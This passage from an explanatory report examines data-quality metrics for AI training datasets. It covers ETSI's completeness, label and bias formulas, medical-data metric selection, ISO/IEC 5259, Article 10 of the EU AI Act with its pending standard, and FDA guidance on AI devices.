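| Time | Pump | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Pressure (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | P001 | 45.2 | 1.5 | 500 |
| 10:05 | P001 | 45.8 | 1.7 | 505 |
| 10:10 | P001 | 46.1 | missing | 510 |
| 10:15 | P001 | missing | 1.6 | 508 |
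| 10:20 | P001 | 47.0 | 1.8 | missing |

The five records should contain 5 × 5 = 25 values, but three are missing, so completeness is 22/25 = 88 percent. Only two of the records are complete. Deleting the other three would raise the score to 100 percent but lose most of the data.

The formula also counts only the gaps in existing records, so it can't check whether a dataset contains all the necessary records, as ETSI's written definition of completeness requires. Availability, another ETSI metric, would reveal missing rows in a log that should have one every five minutes. Neither metric would reveal the severe crashes in the earlier example, because they left no record and didn't happen on a schedule.

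For labels, ETSI compares a dataset with a "gold standard", meaning answers that experts have validated:

label accuracy = labels that match the gold standard / labels checked

In the example, annotators have marked ten objects in road images by naming each object and drawing a box around it. A label is correct if the name is right and the area shared by the annotator's box and the expert's is at least 0.9 of the total area the two boxes cover. Seven labels pass, for a score of 70 percent. Two of the failures are vehicles with the wrong name, and the third is a pedestrian whose box scores 0.88. All three failures count equally, however much danger each might cause on the road. A pedestrian the annotator missed would not affect the score, because there would be no label to check.

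The formula for representation bias compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome:

disparate impact ratio = favourable rate in the protected group / favourable rate in the reference group

If 56 percent of applicants from one group and 80 percent from another get a job interview, the ratio is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias. Despite the metric's name, the ratio doesn't depend on how many people each group has in the dataset. If 300 of 1,000 men and 3 of 10 women have a favourable outcome, the ratio is a perfect 1, even though a model could learn very little about women from ten examples.

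### Engine sensors and census records

ETSI tried its metrics on two public datasets. One contains 20,631 records from NASA's simulation of 100 aircraft engines that gradually wear out. The other contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which programmers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. ETSI chose different metrics for each:

| Metric | Engine sensors | Census records |
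|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100% | 99.1% |
| Consistency | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | Not calculated |
| Traceability | 75% | Not calculated |
| Label quality | Not calculated | 100% |
| Coverage | Not calculated | 100% |
| Representation bias | Not calculated | 0.36 |
| Confidentiality | Not calculated | 0% |

The engine data's accuracy score comes from 192 temperature readings by one sensor on one engine. ETSI counted a reading as accurate if it fell within three standard deviations of the average of those same readings. A sensor that always read 50 degrees too high would score just as well, because its average would also be 50 degrees too high.

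ETSI also checked the readings against an expected range of 640 to 645 degrees. It gives this range in degrees Celsius in one place and in degrees Rankine, an American engineering unit, in another, but 642 degrees Rankine is only about 84 °C. The readings pass in either unit because the check compares only the numbers, like the hospital's weight check that accepted pounds as kilograms. The traceability score was 75 percent partly because the file's documentation doesn't clearly state the units for some sensors.

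The timeliness score of 99.4 percent comes from assumptions about network delay and has little to do with the engines. The dataset is a fixed file, so ETSI simulated sending it over a network with an average delay of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Under those assumptions, about 0.6 percent of the data arrives after the 100-millisecond deadline.

Another sensor measures the temperature of the air entering the engine, and it reads 518.67 degrees Rankine (15 °C) in every record. ETSI's redundancy metric flags this column as carrying no information. The dataset therefore contains no engine taking in freezing or very hot air, which matters more for safety. None of the ten metrics ETSI applied to the engine data would reveal that gap.

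The census scores also need careful interpretation. The file marks missing answers with a question mark, so a program that checked only for blank cells would have reported 100 percent completeness. The perfect label score covers only 153 people, fewer than 0.5 percent of the total, who had made more than $50,000 from selling assets. Their total income must therefore have exceeded $50,000, which made their labels the easiest to get right. The coverage score means only that all five of the census's racial categories appear in the data, and one person from each would have been enough to achieve it.

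The bias ratio is 0.36 because 10.9 percent of the women in the file had high incomes, compared with 30.6 percent of the men. Much of this gap existed in American society, so correcting every error in the file might not change the ratio much. Women also make up only a third of the records, although they were nearly half of the American workforce at the time. The "representation bias" score doesn't measure this shortfall, despite its name.

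ETSI acknowledges many of these limits. It says that true accuracy is often impossible to calculate for data about people, because this would require, for example, comparing reported incomes with tax records. Many metrics, it adds, also need information from outside the dataset, such as system logs, business rules and safe ranges for a sensor. It concludes that assessing data quality is a "context-aware discipline" rather than a mechanical process.

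### Choosing metrics for medical data

The METRIC framework, a more selective approach that medical researchers published in 2024, lists 26 dimensions of data quality for medical AI in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. It doesn't specify how to measure them. *Metric Hub*, the library mentioned at the start of this report, adds 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that are mostly quantitative. The other 12, such as whether the data are relevant to the task, depend more on judgement.

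Calculating all 60 would be wasteful, and many of them need information that a hospital doesn't have. *Metric Hub* therefore provides a decision tree for each of the 14 dimensions. The tree for accuracy works like this:

1. Does a ground truth exist, such as a reference measurement or a repeat of the same measurement? If so, measure how closely the data agree with it.
2. If not, is there a measurement of a blank sample, which contains none of the substance of interest? If so, calculate the smallest amount that the instrument can reliably detect.
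3. If there is neither, calculate the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the signal is.

The team tried this on PTB-XL, a public set of 21,837 recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The dataset had no reference measurements or blank samples, so the tree led to entropy. The average entropy was low, which may mean the recordings contain little noise. But low entropy doesn't show that a recording is correct, because a flat line from a disconnected electrode is also perfectly predictable. The team acknowledges that entropy is not an accuracy metric in the usual sense but defends it as better than nothing.

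The team had no usable metric for label errors, which can do some of the worst damage. Measures of agreement such as kappa require at least two annotators per recording, and many recordings had only one.

Some of the other numbers were easy to misread. The ages in the dataset had a range of 298 years because the publishers had replaced the ages of the oldest patients with 300 to protect their privacy. The range therefore overstates how varied the patients' ages were. Only 37 percent of the background information about patients and recordings was present, but the team doesn't consider this a serious flaw because the list of 26 fields was long and varied.

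The scores did respond sensibly when the team altered the data on purpose. To measure variety, it used the Hill number, which gives the number of equally common groups that would be as varied as the real ones. With shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the version that matches the published results is

Hill number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

With equal numbers of men and women, the Hill number for sex is 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. In a subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, it is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.47. Another subset contained only recordings from one type of device. The Hill number for devices fell from 5.59 to 1, as expected, but the average age also rose from 63 to 71 and the balance between diagnoses got worse. A change in one score can have several causes.

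None of the scores has a pass mark. The team thinks fixed thresholds for all uses are unlikely to exist, since the effect of each dimension probably varies by task. For now, it sees the metrics mainly as a way to compare versions or parts of the same dataset.

### What ISO/IEC 5259 asks for

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Natale, 2024) traces it to older standards for ordinary databases. Those standards defined 15 characteristics of good data, such as accuracy, consistency and traceability, and 63 ways to measure them. The new series reuses 42 of these measures, some adapted for AI.

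It then adds nine characteristics that apply to a whole dataset rather than to single values: auditability, identifiability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness. It treats balance and representativeness as separate characteristics. For example, a set of mole photographs in which half show cancer is balanced, but it doesn't represent a clinic where one mole in a hundred is cancerous. ETSI's representation-bias ratio doesn't measure either of these two characteristics.

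The other parts of the series concern the organisation more than the data. Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 describes the process from planning to disposal, and Part 5 covers governance, including who is responsible. A company that followed these parts well could avoid some of the gaps between teams described earlier. Part 6, on presenting quality results visually, was still under ballot in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

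The standard is voluntary. Natale says its measures are mostly deterministic, meaning they give a single number without a margin of error, and suggests that later versions could use statistical methods. A margin of error matters when a team checks only a sample. If 49 of 50 sampled labels are correct, the score is 98 percent, but the true share of correct labels in the full dataset could plausibly be as low as 89 percent.

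### A dataset that passes

A dataset can get excellent scores and still produce an unsafe model. Take the earlier example of 100,000 screening images, in which one clinic recorded all 200 of its diseased patients as healthy. Suppose that ten clinics supplied the images and that everything else about the data is perfect:

| What the team measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness of all required fields | 100% |
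| Records that are not duplicates | 100% |
| Clinics that appear in the dataset | 10 of 10 |
| Records with a documented origin | 100% |
| Recorded disease rate in women divided by rate in men | 1.00 |
| Label accuracy, if experts check every label | 99.8% |
| Correct labels among diseased patients at the one clinic | 0 of 200 |

A model that can recognise the clinic may learn to label every patient there healthy. Experts would probably check only a sample of the labels. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two of the wrong labels on average, and might contain none.

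The team could have caught the problem by using one of ETSI's formulas to compare recorded disease rates between clinics instead of between men and women. The ratio for this clinic would have been zero. But no general list of metrics can specify which groups to compare, so someone has to suspect that clinics label patients differently.

A low score can also have no effect on a model's performance. The census file scored 0 percent for confidentiality because none of its sensitive information was encrypted. That is a privacy problem, but encrypting the stored file would not change the model's predictions. Raising a score can even make a model worse, as automatic removal of duplicates sometimes did in the *CleanML* experiments.

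### Do better scores mean better models?

There is some evidence that scores can track performance. The review of 27 studies by Gopinath and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers added noise to sensor data and calculated a quality score at each stage. As the score fell, the model's prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling straight line.)

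The experiment made that figure easy to achieve, because the researchers built the score from measures of data quality and then damaged the data in a way those measures can detect. The result shows that the score tracked the model's error under that kind of noise, but real datasets differ in many ways at once, and some flaws, such as the clinic's wrong labels, barely affect the usual scores. To find out whether scores predict performance more generally, researchers would need to score many real datasets, then train models on them and test the models on independently checked cases.

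The other studies in the review provide only parts of this evidence. In a simulation of aircraft hydraulics, a model caught 91.1 percent of faults, but only 78.3 percent when a sensor was gradually failing. This confirms that bad data can do harm, but not that a general score would have given a warning. One study proposed a trust score for food-supply records but did not validate the formula end to end, and another proposed a quality coefficient for power companies but did not test its thresholds against real outcomes.

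People often infer from a model's good performance that its training data is good, and *Metric Hub* warns against this too. Performance also depends on the model's design and training. Adding rare cases and more varied patients to the data can lower the average score while making the model more useful in a clinic.

### Evidence for a particular claim

A team can instead start with what the developer claims the model can do. Suppose the developer claims that the screening model misses at most 5 percent of diseased patients at each of the ten clinics. The team needs to know how many confirmed cases it has from each clinic, how doctors confirmed them, and whether the images came from the cameras now in use. By the rule of three, it needs about 60 independent test cases per clinic with no misses. The team would notice the clinic with the wrong labels because it would have no recorded cases.

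Gopinath and colleagues argue for this kind of evidence. They say that, in practice, it should be judged by whether it supports a specific action under stated conditions, and that the result doesn't have to be pass or fail. For example, a company could use the model at nine clinics, exclude the tenth and send that clinic's old tissue samples for review.

The approach requires new evidence for every new claim, and a publisher who releases a dataset for anyone to use can't foresee all the claims people will make. Developers may also choose a narrow claim because it is easy to support, or overlook the failure that matters most. General scores take less work to produce, quickly reveal gross faults such as an empty column, and give buyers a common vocabulary.

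Averaging general scores can hide a serious fault. ETSI's integrity score is the mean of completeness, accuracy and consistency. If all the values are present and consistent but three in ten are wrong, the integrity score is (100 + 70 + 100)/3 = 90 percent. A publisher can help buyers by also providing the underlying counts, such as confirmed cases by clinic, camera and age group, so that buyers can test their own claims.

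### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to how much harm they might do. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. It applies to training data, validation data (used to choose among candidate models) and test data. If developers build a high-risk system without training a model, it applies only to the test data.

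*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the wording of Article 10. Davenport leads the working group drafting the matching technical standard. The article's central sentence, in paragraph 3, contains several phrases that need interpretation.

The data must be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". The Act gives no number for "sufficiently", and people could reasonably read the phrase in two ways. The dataset could mirror the population, or it could contain enough people from every group for the model to work well for each of them. These two readings can conflict. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of a hospital's patients and 1 percent of the group has a disease. A dataset of 10,000 patients that mirrors the hospital will include 200 people from the group, of whom two are ill. To reach the 60 cases in the example above, the hospital would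 need data on 300,000 patients if it kept the same proportions, or it could deliberately collect data on 6,000 people from the group. The second dataset would be less like the hospital's population, but a model trained on it would probably be safer for the group.

The data must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, lacked this qualification and set a standard that no large dataset could have met. The final wording requires an effort but doesn't specify how much. A large company could pay three experts to check every label, which a small one might be unable to afford. The phrase also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, although 200 wrong labels from one clinic can do more harm than 2,000 random ones. Grammatically, it applies only to errors and completeness, so a developer can't use it to excuse unrepresentative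 data.

The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" ties all these requirements to a use, like the older definition of quality as fitness for use. Paragraph 3 also requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the purpose requires. A model trained on mole photographs from Oslo would therefore need more justification before a clinic in Athens used it.

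Paragraph 2 lists the practices that developers must follow, and several of them match problems described in earlier sections:

- They must consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody first collected them.
- They must state their assumptions about what the data measure. An insurer that treats its past decisions as correct answers would have to write that assumption down.
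- They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, especially when a system's output affects its later inputs, as in the poaching example.
- They must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

The last duty limits how far a developer can rely on "to the best extent possible". For example, a team that cannot get complete data on severe crashes still has to identify the gap and consider what to do about it.

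These rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

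### Writing the terms into a standard

A technical standard is meant to turn the Act's phrases into instructions. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is drafting one on the quality and governance of datasets, called prEN 18284. Following it will be voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

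Work on the draft began in September 2024, and the standard will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. An outline that Davenport presented in June 2025 has separate chapters for raw data and for annotations, and others on releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset. It also covers keeping test data independent of training data in meaning, which could rule out near-copies that a simple search for duplicates would miss.

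The hardest part of writing a standard is deciding when data are good enough. A fixed minimum, such as 60 cases per group, will be too low for some uses and impossible to meet for others. If the standard only tells developers to choose and justify a threshold, two companies could follow it correctly and reach very different results. *Metric Hub* sets no fixed thresholds, which suggests that researchers can't yet supply numbers that would work for every use.

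The drafters have already left out paragraph 5 of Article 10 because of its wording. It allowed developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. Davenport explained that the committee did not know how to standardise such terms and had little earlier work to draw on. Omitting the paragraph mattered less because it permitted this use but did not require it. Smith describes the same difficulty for the AI Act's standards generally in *What happened*, where regulators want standards in areas that have no established practice. The committee is also unusually large and diverse, which slows agreement.

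In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft approved in its public enquiry will skip the usual final vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next edition. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a first edition with known, uncorrected faults.

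In February 2026, the drafters were still revising prEN 18284 after a three-day workshop in Delft. ETUC reported that the drafters aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government information sheet from July, still listed the standard as under development.

A related standard, on quality management at companies that make high-risk AI, has moved faster. It failed its public enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October, after a Commission decision. The dataset standard could also advance quickly once it reaches a vote, though it may be harder to agree on. A quality-management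 standard mostly describes procedures, and it is easier to agree that a company must have a procedure for checking its data than on how representative the data must be.

### The American approach to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no rule like Article 10 for the datasets behind AI medical devices. It decides whether a company may sell a particular device for a particular use, and the data are part of the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective for that use or, for most AI devices, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

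The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, how they established the correct answers, and how they kept the test data separate from the training data. It also recommends that they show that the data represent the device's intended patients, and report how well the device works for different groups of patients. A manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law.

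The two systems share many substantive requirements. The main difference is that Article 10 sets requirements for the datasets themselves, which a developer can breach even if the model performs well in tests. The American system puts more weight on the performance of the finished device. This focuses the evaluation on a specific claim, but it relies heavily on the test data, which may contain the same mistakes as the training data.

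Under final FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can also submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, such as retraining, how the manufacturer will manage the new data and which tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company could then add training images from a new type of camera within months, but planned tests that used only images from the old cameras could miss a failure on the new ones.
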